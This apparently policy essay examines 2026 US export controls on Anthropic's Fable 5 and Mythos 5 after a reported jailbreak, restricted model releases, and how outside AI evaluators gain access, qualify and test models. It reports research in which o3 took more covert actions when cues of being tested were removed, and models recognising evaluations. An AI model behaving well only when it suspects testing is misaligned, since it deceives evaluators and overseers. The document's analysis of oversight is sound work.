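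The other disagreement is about what attackers could use instead. Moonshot says it aims not to release weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By that standard, an open-weight model adds little danger if hosted models are already more skilled. But the strongest hosted models refuse most advanced hacking requests from unapproved users, so the best open-weight model may be the most capable hacking tool available to an attacker without approved access. It would be better to compare a new open-weight model with what that attacker can already get from other open-weight models and from hosted models with their safeguards on.

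If vetted defenders get a powerful hosted model several months before an open-weight model reaches the same level, they can fix the flaws it finds in the meantime. This is a reason to delay the release of some weights and to give more defenders early access to hosted models. It is a weaker reason for a permanent ban by one country, because developers elsewhere can publish similar weights. China may add its own restrictions. Draft export controls it proposed in October would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that find vulnerabilities.

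## Government orders that name nationalities and approved organisations

A government has little power over weights that people have already downloaded, but it can order the company that runs a hosted model to cut off customers. The US government did this in June 2026. It barred users of Anthropic's two newest models by nationality, and two weeks later it exempted a list of approved organisations. Both were rules by role, and the government did not publish its evidence or the criteria for getting on the list.

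### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump began with a voluntary scheme. His executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave federal agencies 60 days to design a framework for testing the most capable models before release. The National Security Agency would use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government would choose together. Under section 3(c), nothing in the scheme authorises agencies to require a licence, preclearance or permit for a new model.

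He also told the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. That part of the order relies on a function rule, because unauthorised hacking is a crime whoever does it.

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the 30-day period comes before release to trusted partners, and that the order sets no limit on how long those partners may have a model to themselves. News reports often described the period instead as a review before public release.

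### The letter of 12 June and the shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. It also released Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards, to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped to test Fable 5 and had approved its release (The Straits Times, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Officials then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

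At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Its main requirement was that Anthropic obtain an individual licence before exporting either model to any country or providing it to any "foreign person", wherever located, according to the text quoted in the Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report. In US export law, this term covers people who are neither citizens nor lawful permanent residents, and also companies not incorporated in the United States, so it included some of Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and it disabled both models for every customer.

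Accounts differ on why Anthropic cut off Americans too. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, 12 June, Anthropic wrote that it had to disable the models for everyone "to ensure compliance", but did not claim that it was unable to tell foreign users from Americans. On 15 June, Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, and Tech Policy Press gave the same reason. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), wrote that Anthropic had announced that blocking only foreigners was not technically feasible at short notice, though the 12 June statement contains no such claim. On 30 June, Anthropic explained that the order took effect immediately and that it had "no reliable way to verify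 nationality in real-time". This leaves open whether it could have built a check given several weeks.

Checking users' nationality would have been difficult in any case. A payment card or network address suggests where a customer lives, but not her citizenship. Anthropic could have asked for identity documents, but a driving licence doesn't prove citizenship, and a business account may have thousands of users whom only their employer can identify. If a check wrongly admitted even 1 in 1,000 foreign users and 100 million tried to log in, 100,000 would get through, and each could be a breach of the order. After the shutdown, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) to consider whether they need controls to establish their users' nationality.

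A nationality rule was also poorly suited to the reported flaw, because a jailbreak works for anyone who knows it. As worded, the letter did not stop an American criminal in Ohio from using Fable 5, but it barred a Canadian repairing a hospital's software. According to Reuters, Lutnick said he was concerned that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. A nationality rule is more relevant to that danger, but a foreign service could still use an American's account.

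### From nationality to a list of organisations

Lutnick eased the restrictions in a second letter on 26 June. The letter exempted organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

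The list was much easier to apply than the nationality rule, because Anthropic no longer had to find out whether an engineer at a listed company was Canadian. But Anthropic restored Mythos 5 one organisation at a time, so people at unlisted companies still had no access. They included Americans working in the United States, for whom the first letter had never required a licence.

The figure of roughly 100 approved organisations is plausible but seems to rest on one news report, Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), which broke the news of the second letter. Semafor wrote of "more than 100 US institutions", including major companies and government agencies, but did not name them or explain the count. The parts of the letter that Semafor and Axios quoted contain no number, and Anthropic referred only to "a set of US organizations". Semafor also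 reported that US officials had worried about Mythos reaching partners too closely linked to China, which may help explain why the government wanted to approve organisations individually.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him explaining that BIS, the export-control agency, had evaluated the remaining risk that the models would be diverted. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick said the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July.

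| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Listed organisations, including their foreign employees |
| 1 July | The public | Approved US organisations, with talks under way on admitting more partners |

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the technique Amazon reported, so part of the solution was a stricter function rule that applied to users of every nationality. The company also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and set aside computing power for government testing and research. After the government dropped the licence requirement, it kept some influence over who got Mythos 5, because Anthropic was still coordinating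 with it on giving the model to more Glasswing partners, both American and foreign.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Lutnick's first letter was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence. BIS had previously sent such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used the power over emerging technologies.

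These grounds apply only if export law covers the model and treats customers who use it as receiving an export. The model's weights are the easiest part to bring within the law, according to Rozenshtein, because they are the technology itself. But ordinary customers never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would have affected mainly Anthropic's foreign employees, perhaps including researchers the company needed to fix the jailbreak.

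Commerce therefore had to treat remote use as an export. For foreigners inside the United States, it relied on the deemed-export rule, which applies when someone "releases" technology or source code to a foreign person. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, argues that answering a prompt releases neither, because the customer sees the answer but not the weights, architecture or source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that merely potential access to a technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS also said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its supporters thought existing law did not cover it.

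Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can extract some of the technology through distillation, by training its own model on the restricted model's answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese developers do this, so it would be awkward for the company to deny the risk.

The Harvard Law Review essay answers this with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the human-readable source code from it, slowly and with difficulty, yet the export regulations exclude object code from the definition of a deemed export. If handing over object code isn't a release just because someone might reconstruct the source code, it is hard to see why giving access to a model should be a release just because someone might distill it. The comparison is persuasive because a person with the object code has the whole program, while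 a model's customer has only its answers. Commerce could respond that the exclusion names object code and not AI models. But distillation would still be a weak reason for such a broad order, since it takes a great many queries and the letter also covered a foreign customer who sent only one.

Another theory, which Rozenshtein raises, is that some answers are themselves controlled technology. Export law defines "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some tools for cyberattacks are controlled. A working exploit sent to a foreign user might therefore qualify, and the user would clearly have received it. However, Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole, without specifying types of answer or the controlled items they might help someone build. An order limited to dangerous answers would have been closer to a function rule, and Anthropic could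 have tried to enforce it with classifiers instead of nationality checks.

The order's worldwide scope is also hard to justify. The military-intelligence provision refers to particular countries, but the letter covered every foreign person from any country. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave a factual basis for fearing foreign military intelligence, but knows of no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds.

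On 23 June Legion, a US company that makes software for litigation lawyers, sued the government in federal court in Washington, arguing that the order exceeded the government's statutory authority. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reported that some of Legion's developers are Canadians working from Canada, and that the company described the loss of Fable 5 as an "existential" harm. Legion dropped its claims after the government withdrew the controls, as Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. The case therefore produced no ruling on whether access to a hosted model is an export, and Commerce could send a similar letter to another developer. BIS's November rule on renting chips to Chinese companies raises a related question about its power over remote access.

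### GPT-5.6 and the trusted partners

The government restricted an OpenAI model in June without any published order. On 26 June, the day of the second letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of customers instead of the public. An Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, puts the group at roughly 20 and describes them as approved by the administration. OpenAI, in milder terms, said that it had limited the preview at the government's request and had told the government which partners were participating. It did not name the customers publicly, and it objected to such a process becoming the long-term default.

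The administration cleared a general release on 8 July, and Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI began it the next day. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the action against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. OpenAI presented the limited release as a temporary step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process, so it may have had other reasons to cooperate. But it had just seen a competitor lose its two newest models, which made refusal look risky.

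The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August. CBS News reported on 10 September that it was still unpublished, and in early November the administration was still refusing to release details. Outsiders therefore could not see the standard a model had to meet if its developer chose to take part.

Trump's order never defines "trusted partner", so it is equally unclear how an organisation becomes one. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* suggested that membership might be among the most sought-after privileges in corporate America. Just Security cites the law firm A&O Shearman, which noted the absence of criteria and urged companies to approach the relevant agencies "proactively". That advice is more useful to a company with lawyers in Washington than to a rural hospital, even though the order names rural hospitals among the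 institutions that agencies should help to obtain cybersecurity tools.

The developers' own programmes are more open in this respect. A firm that Anthropic rejects can compare its application with the published requirements, but a company left off the government's list can't tell whether it was omitted because it lacks security controls, because it lacks political connections, or because nobody considered it.

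### The dispute over emergency powers

Supporters of the June order argue that officials had to act quickly. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a serious jailbreak. According to Rozenshtein's summary of his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused. If officials believe that hundreds of millions of people can reach a dangerous tool, they have good reason not to wait months for ordinary rulemaking. Publishing the evidence might also teach attackers the technique. If the order cuts off a hosted model, access can be restored later.

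Members of Congress questioned Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler replied that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global. Some critics accept the need for emergency powers. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe releases if Congress creates a fair and transparent process for using it. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

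But the evidence for an emergency was weak. Anthropic had found in tests that several less capable models, which remained available, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford University and an executive at an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those that other public models pose. If he is right, the order gave very little protection and deprived defenders of a useful tool. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, argues that the order hurt cyber defenders and angered Europeans.

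Secrecy makes these claims harder to test. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick asking for the factual basis of the order, the criteria for lifting it and the name of whoever would decide (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They also asked whether the department had tested other developers' models to the same standard. Londoño (2026) criticises the secrecy of the August framework in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute. He accepts that the government should classify details an attacker could use, but sees no reason to hide the evaluation criteria or the definition of a covered model.

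Secret criteria also make favouritism hard to rule out. The administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. This doesn't prove that politics caused the order, since Sacks gave a security reason and the government lifted the controls within three weeks. But a company under secret rules cannot easily show that officials treated it worse than its competitors. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical president who names one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the other's.

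The government's use of export law also drew criticism. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use unprecedented. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, by a supporter of AI oversight, objects that the administration used export controls ten days after disclaiming mandatory licensing, and calls them the "least answerable" tool available.

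The need for speed is a reasonable argument for a short suspension while experts examine a flaw, but it does not explain why the criteria for trusted partners were still secret months later. The Center for American Progress proposes that Congress give the president a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. The president could still act quickly, but officials would have to defend the decision afterwards.

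A published test of how serious a jailbreak is would also help. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how much more a jailbreak lets a user do than existing tools, how many harmful tasks it unlocks, how much effort an attack would take and how easily someone could discover the technique. Amazon's finding would probably have scored low on the comparison with existing tools. The companies have an interest in a high threshold for government action, so a public body would need to check their scores.

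### The UK AI Security Institute's access

The White House also asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the UK AI Security Institute their newest models until the US government had tested them, according to the Indian newspaper Mint, citing Politico. The institute, a UK government body, tests advanced models before release under voluntary arrangements with developers, and it had already helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch. A US official said that the developers were American companies and that the White House wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners.

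Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, which the company said was available only to a set of US organisations. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee but added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The institute later tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 and published results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). These tests are consistent with the White House's request, which would let the institute test a model after US agencies had.

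This was a role rule for evaluators, because the institute's place in the queue depended on its nationality rather than its competence or how securely it handled models. The US government has an understandable reason to go first if a new model can find unknown flaws in American power stations, because every additional tester could leak them. But the delay also has a drawback for Americans, because a second team with different methods may find a weakness that the first missed, and the developer can fix it most easily before release. If US agencies use their full 30 days and the developer releases the model a week later, the British team has a week to test it and the developer has even less time to act on the results.

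## Who qualifies as an outside evaluator

The White House could ask developers to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute because the institute has no legal right to test them. Almost all outside evaluators (people or bodies outside a developer that test or audit its models) also lack this right. They don't need to pass an examination or hold a licence. A developer agrees to give them more access than an ordinary customer gets, and researchers without such an agreement have to test the public version.

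### How an evaluator gets access

The developer chooses the evaluator, and the two sign a contract or a memorandum of understanding. The terms can cover which version of the model the evaluator receives, whether the safeguards are on, how long the tests may last, what internal information the developer will share and what the evaluator may publish. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes these decisions as ad hoc and the security requirements as inconsistent.

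Developers hire outsiders for three kinds of work, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). Some evaluators confirm the developer's own results by repeating its tests or checking its reasoning. Others test the model with methods they choose themselves. A third group supplies expertise or staff that the developer lacks. Those who use their own methods are the most likely to find a danger the developer never thought to test for. The Forum's member companies decide which kind of work they need, when, and in how much depth.

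The right to publish also matters, because a non-disclosure agreement can keep embarrassing results from the public as well as methods of defeating safeguards from attackers.

The table below shows what some of the main evaluators do and what access they have reportedly received.

| Evaluator | Main subject | Examples of access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Deception and hidden goals | Less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025; in a joint project with OpenAI, the ability to edit a model's written reasoning |
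| METR | How much work a model can do on its own | An OpenAI model's written reasoning, and OpenAI's assurance that METR's findings did not contradict its internal results |
| UK AI Security Institute | Several security fields, for the UK government | Less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5; details of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | National security, for the US government | Details of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards |

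The two government bodies received unusually full details of the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues report that these included several versions of the classifiers, the classifiers' scores, descriptions of their design and lists of known weaknesses. Other evaluators specialise by subject. The evaluator Irregular tests hacking skills, and SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra's biology safeguards in 2026. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) works on methods of auditing developers.

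### Access levels and the EU's "appropriate" access

The EU's Code of Practice requires developers that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but it does not specify what that means for each kind of test. Charnock and colleagues tried to make the term more precise by treating access to the model, information about it, and time as separate dimensions.

Deeper access can save an evaluator a lot of work. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer to a question once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who can only ask questions would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. An evaluator who can see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to choose each word, can calculate the probability of that answer directly, but only if they think to check for it.

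Information about a model helps evaluators interpret its test results. If a model fails a biology test, the evaluator needs to know whether the developer removed the subject from the training data or merely instructed the model not to discuss it, because a user might get around the instruction much more easily.

The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't build new tests or repeat ones that failed for technical reasons, so they can only run tests they already have.

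Charnock and colleagues combine the three dimensions into access levels and match each level to one of the Code's standards for "appropriate".

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries to several versions, including one that refuses less, with filters on or off; the model's written reasoning | Topics included in and excluded from training; the model's standing instructions; a description of its safeguards | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
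| AL2 | Also fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, log-probabilities and classifier responses | Also detailed methods of the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days | "State of the art" |
| AL3 | Also full access to the model's internal states and its classifiers | Also a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for models with significantly greater capabilities, and AL3 when a decision to release a model depends on the evaluation. The dimensions can't fully replace one another. For example, an evaluator with every document about a model may still miss a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour) that inspecting the model's internals would reveal.

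The levels are one reading of the Code, and the European Commission could adopt another. Developers' practice also appears to fall short of them. "Best practice" in the Code means practice that developers generally accept, yet the evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a quarter of the time AL1 requires. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried AL3's full access on a closed model. They relied on public reports, so some evaluators may have had better terms than those reports show.

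### The arguments for and against deeper access

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, argues that asking a model questions is no longer enough to evaluate it, because models increasingly recognise tests. A model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested could pass an evaluation and still be dangerous in use.

Apollo and OpenAI measured this effect in OpenAI's o3 model by editing its written reasoning, which an evaluator with ordinary access could not have done. When they removed passages suggesting that the model was being tested, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

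Written reasoning doesn't reveal everything either. When Anthropic examined the internal states of Claude Mythos Preview, it found signs that the model recognised a test in 6.5% of cases, but its written reasoning showed this in only 0.8%. Apollo Research therefore wants outside evaluators to have access to written reasoning, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards and the model's intermediate activations. It also proposes giving outsiders access equivalent to that of the developer's own testers, unless the developer can show that outsiders don't need it.

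Apollo has a commercial interest in this argument, since deeper access would make its services more valuable, but the o3 experiment supports the argument. The parity rule is weak when a developer examines little itself, because the developer would then have to give outsiders little access.

The argument against deeper access is that it gives evaluators more to steal or leak. Researchers have used log-probabilities to work out details of a hosted model's design, and someone with full access might recover some of its weights. An evaluator who works for several developers could also accidentally carry one company's methods to another. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model then appeared on a public file-sharing network.

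Hurel and colleagues compare these dangers in an Access–Risk Matrix, which rates how much each kind of access contributes to each security risk. A "High" rating means that an attack would be significantly harder without that access. The table below gives some of the ratings.

| Access | Model theft | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | Medium | Not rated | High | Low |
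| Reading the model's internals | High | Not rated | Medium | High |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not rated | Medium | Low | High |

Even plain queries carry some risk, because a dishonest evaluator could use them to develop jailbreaks or train a copy of the model. Being able to change a model's internals is the most dangerous overall. These risk ratings are expert judgements, informed by research and by workshops held in late 2025, rather than measured rates of theft or leaks. The project, which Google supported, did not cover evaluations by government regulators.

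The matrix supports withholding weights more strongly than it supports restricting all white-box testing. Its rating for reading a model's internals covers both copying the weights and viewing the activations, but the "high" rating for theft is mainly due to copying. Testing through a remote interface, which keeps the weights on the developer's servers, greatly reduces that risk, but an evaluator could still leak what they learn. Hurel and colleagues therefore also recommend assessing an evaluator's security before granting access. Large firms will find this role rule easier to satisfy than small ones will.

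### How the law defines a qualified evaluator or auditor

An evaluator tests a model, while an auditor checks whether a company has done what it promised or what the law requires. An auditor may need to read the results of a dangerous-capability evaluation without running one. Recent rules use both terms, and the qualities they require differ.

| Rule | Competence | Independence | Security | Type of institution | Who checks |
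|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code: evaluators chosen by developers | Knowledge of the risk and experience in testing models | Independent and external | Adequate information security, and a promise to protect confidential information | Any | The developer first, then the Commission |
| EU AI Act: experts chosen by the Commission | Expertise in AI | Independent of AI providers | Duty of confidentiality | Individual experts, including members of the Act's scientific panel | The Commission |
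| Illinois SB 315: auditors | "Demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety | No financial interest between auditor and developer | The developer may set conditions | Any third party | The developer first; the state can sue later |
| White House accord: auditors or evaluators | Not specified | Independent and external | Not specified | Any | The company and a committee of its board |

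The Code excuses a developer from using outside evaluators if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed, or if an early search finds nobody qualified. The second exception is sensible while there are few evaluators, but the developer runs the search. The AI Act gives the Commission a stronger power. It can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and the developer cannot replace them with a firm it prefers. The Commission can also demand access to the model, including its source code.

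Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, requires frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the developer pays the auditor but may not make payment depend on the results. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, though the developer may require the auditor to read material on its premises or forbid note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

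Latham & Watkins write that the audit covers compliance with the whole Act, while DLA Piper (2026) refers only to the section on developers' safety frameworks. Under either description, the auditor does not have to run new tests on the model. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards. Those standards can guide how an auditor gathers evidence, but the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that no technical standards exist for frontier capability tests. Two competent auditors could therefore disagree about whether a developer's biology tests were adequate.

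It's unclear how many firms will qualify. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that Didech, the bill's sponsor in the Illinois House, pointed to small specialist firms and large international accounting firms. Latham & Watkins is less optimistic, because accountants may not understand AI safety and safety researchers may have no experience with formal audits. A partnership between accountants and safety researchers might satisfy the law, since an auditor can contract with technical experts.

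The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, has the fewest conditions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that an independent external auditor or evaluator must assess whether each company's internal controls work. The accord has no legal force and does not create a government-appointed auditor or prescribe a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026. Their minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The auditors may therefore start work before the standards they are supposed to check exist.

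### Accreditation, certification and registration

Governments could also decide in advance who is qualified. They have three main ways to do so, and each produces a different role rule.

| Scheme | Who gets the status | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | An organisation | That the firm has sound methods, security and rules on conflicts of interest | A weak employee in a good firm |
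| Certification | An individual | That a person has the necessary knowledge or experience | The employer's security and financial interests |
| Registration | Either | Who is doing the work and how to contact them | Skill, unless entry to the register requires proof of it |

An accredited laboratory that lost its only biologist might keep its accreditation until the next inspection, although it could no longer judge biology tests well. A certified biologist could take her certificate to a new firm, but the certificate would not show whether that firm stored dangerous results safely. A register with no entry test is the cheapest scheme to run, and it lets the authorities exclude someone after misconduct, as long as the law reserves the work for people on the register.

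In its 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance, the UK government favoured starting with professional certification or registration. It considered accrediting firms premature because an accreditation body needs agreed standards to assess them against. That order makes sense for a young field, but a certified evaluator would still need a developer's permission to see a model's internals. Hurel and colleagues quote the roadmap's finding that evaluators "struggle to access the information they need".

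Evaluators have tried to address this with their own standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, it requires enough technical access for the test and recommends sharing system prompts, earlier internal results and known weaknesses. AEF-1 also recommends letting evaluators fine-tune any model that users can fine-tune. These conditions apply to the evaluation, not to the evaluator's credentials. An evaluator could refuse a contract that didn't meet them, but it would lose the fee, and a less demanding competitor might accept.

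A draft US federal bill would go further than voluntary accreditation by requiring a licence to carry out mandatory audits of large developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it for comment in June, according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), from Obernolte's office. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that CAISI's director would license "independent verification organizations". Large developers would have to hire one to audit them twice a year, and the director could order extra audits.

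A compulsory licence keeps out incompetent evaluators, but it may also keep out good new ones. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo associated with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues prefer accreditation, an official endorsement that need not reduce the number of evaluators. Because specialists are scarce, accreditation is probably the better choice for ordinary testing. Licensing is easier to justify for work that involves model weights or classified information, where a single dishonest evaluator could do lasting damage.

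### Which tests need a government evaluator

Thurnherr and colleagues use two steps to decide who should develop each evaluation. They first identify who is capable, based on the skills, money and model access the work requires and whether it involves classified information. They then choose the most suitable of the capable candidates, considering speed, independence and whether a public body could tell if the finished test was faulty.

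They apply the method to three examples:

- A test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon, with deep access to the model, may require classified knowledge. They assign it to government institutes.
- A study of whether a model helps novices use public information about biology needs experts but not secrets. They recommend that governments fund several outside groups, and perhaps require developers to run studies that others can verify.
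- A test of hacking skills that uses only ordinary queries gets the same answer, because much of the expertise is outside government.

The memo is about who designs a test, and a different body might run it. But it warns that the two jobs are hard to separate, since an evaluator often needs to know how a test was built to interpret the result. The memo's method also shows why a single list of approved evaluators would work badly. A university group might be the best choice for the second test but unable to get the information needed for the first.

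### When the company chooses its own evaluator

The company being evaluated usually chooses and pays its evaluator, and none of these qualifications removes that main conflict of interest. An evaluator that depends on a few developers for its income has a reason to avoid upsetting them. Illinois's ban on payment by results doesn't remove that reason, because a developer can pay this year's fee in full and hire someone else next year. An evaluator with many clients depends less on each one, but it also holds more companies' secrets.

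Even honest evaluators can't prevent a developer from selecting among their results. Suppose a model has a serious flaw, and three qualified evaluators each have an independent 70% chance of finding it. If the developer must publish all three reports, there is a 97% chance that at least one will describe the flaw. If it may choose which to publish, there is a 66% chance that at least one report will miss the flaw, and the developer can publish only that one. Accreditation would not prevent this, because all three evaluators did competent work.

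A requirement to disclose every evaluation and its main result would help more. Illinois partly does this by requiring developers to publish a version of each annual audit report and disclose the involvement of outside evaluators in assessing catastrophic risks. A developer could still hire a consultant to find problems before the official audit, which is useful if the developer then fixes them but less so if it only learns which documents to prepare. Redactions also weaken disclosure, because the developer makes them first and the public can't see what it removed.

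Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that public bodies act as brokers, negotiating access for evaluators. Evaluators would then depend less on the developer's goodwill, and officials could see whether the contract covered the right risks. But a broker needs legal power as well as expertise: the UK institute, a capable public body, still did not get access to Mythos 5.1.

The draft federal bill would give CAISI some of that power. The licensed organisations would report to CAISI after each audit, so a developer could not hide a bad result. Developers would apparently still choose among the licensed organisations, which could compete by being easy to work with. CAISI would have to watch for unusually lenient auditors and be willing to take away their licences.

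The Commission's power to appoint experts deals with the conflict most directly, because the developer neither chooses the evaluator nor decides what access is enough. But the Commission must find experts outside an industry that employs many of the best, and it can probably examine only a few models this way. An appointed evaluator can also be biased towards the government that chose it. That risk is greater when the government is a customer of the developer or in a dispute with it, as the US government was with Anthropic.

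A public body could reduce both kinds of influence by keeping a list of accredited evaluators and assigning one at random to each developer. Developers would pay into a common fund instead of paying their own evaluator. Illinois already plans to charge large developers a fee to cover administration of its law, SB 315, so it has a way to collect the money. However, the law lets each developer choose its own auditor.

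## Testing without the developer's permission

Researchers can test a hosted model through an ordinary account even if the developer hasn't chosen them as evaluators, and they have found many jailbreaks this way. But unlike contracted evaluators, they don't have permission to attack the model, so they risk losing their accounts and possibly being sued.

### What an uninvited researcher risks

Suppose Ruth, a doctoral student in Boston, suspects that a hosted model gives dangerous laboratory advice when asked in Zulu. She plans to send 2,000 prompts from her own paid account, count the harmful answers and publish the rate.

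A tester's first problem is the terms of use, the contract she accepted when she opened her account. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that the terms of popular AI systems prohibited jailbreaks and other common kinds of safety research. The developer can enforce the contract by closing her account or suing her.

She is much more likely to lose the account. Her 2,000 attempts to get dangerous advice look like an attack to the developer's monitoring software. A suspension would also interrupt any other work she does with the model. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing works. Suspended users can lose hundreds of dollars in fees, and bans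 on a credit card or email address make it harder to open a new account. Only three of the seven companies in the study appeared to have an appeals process.

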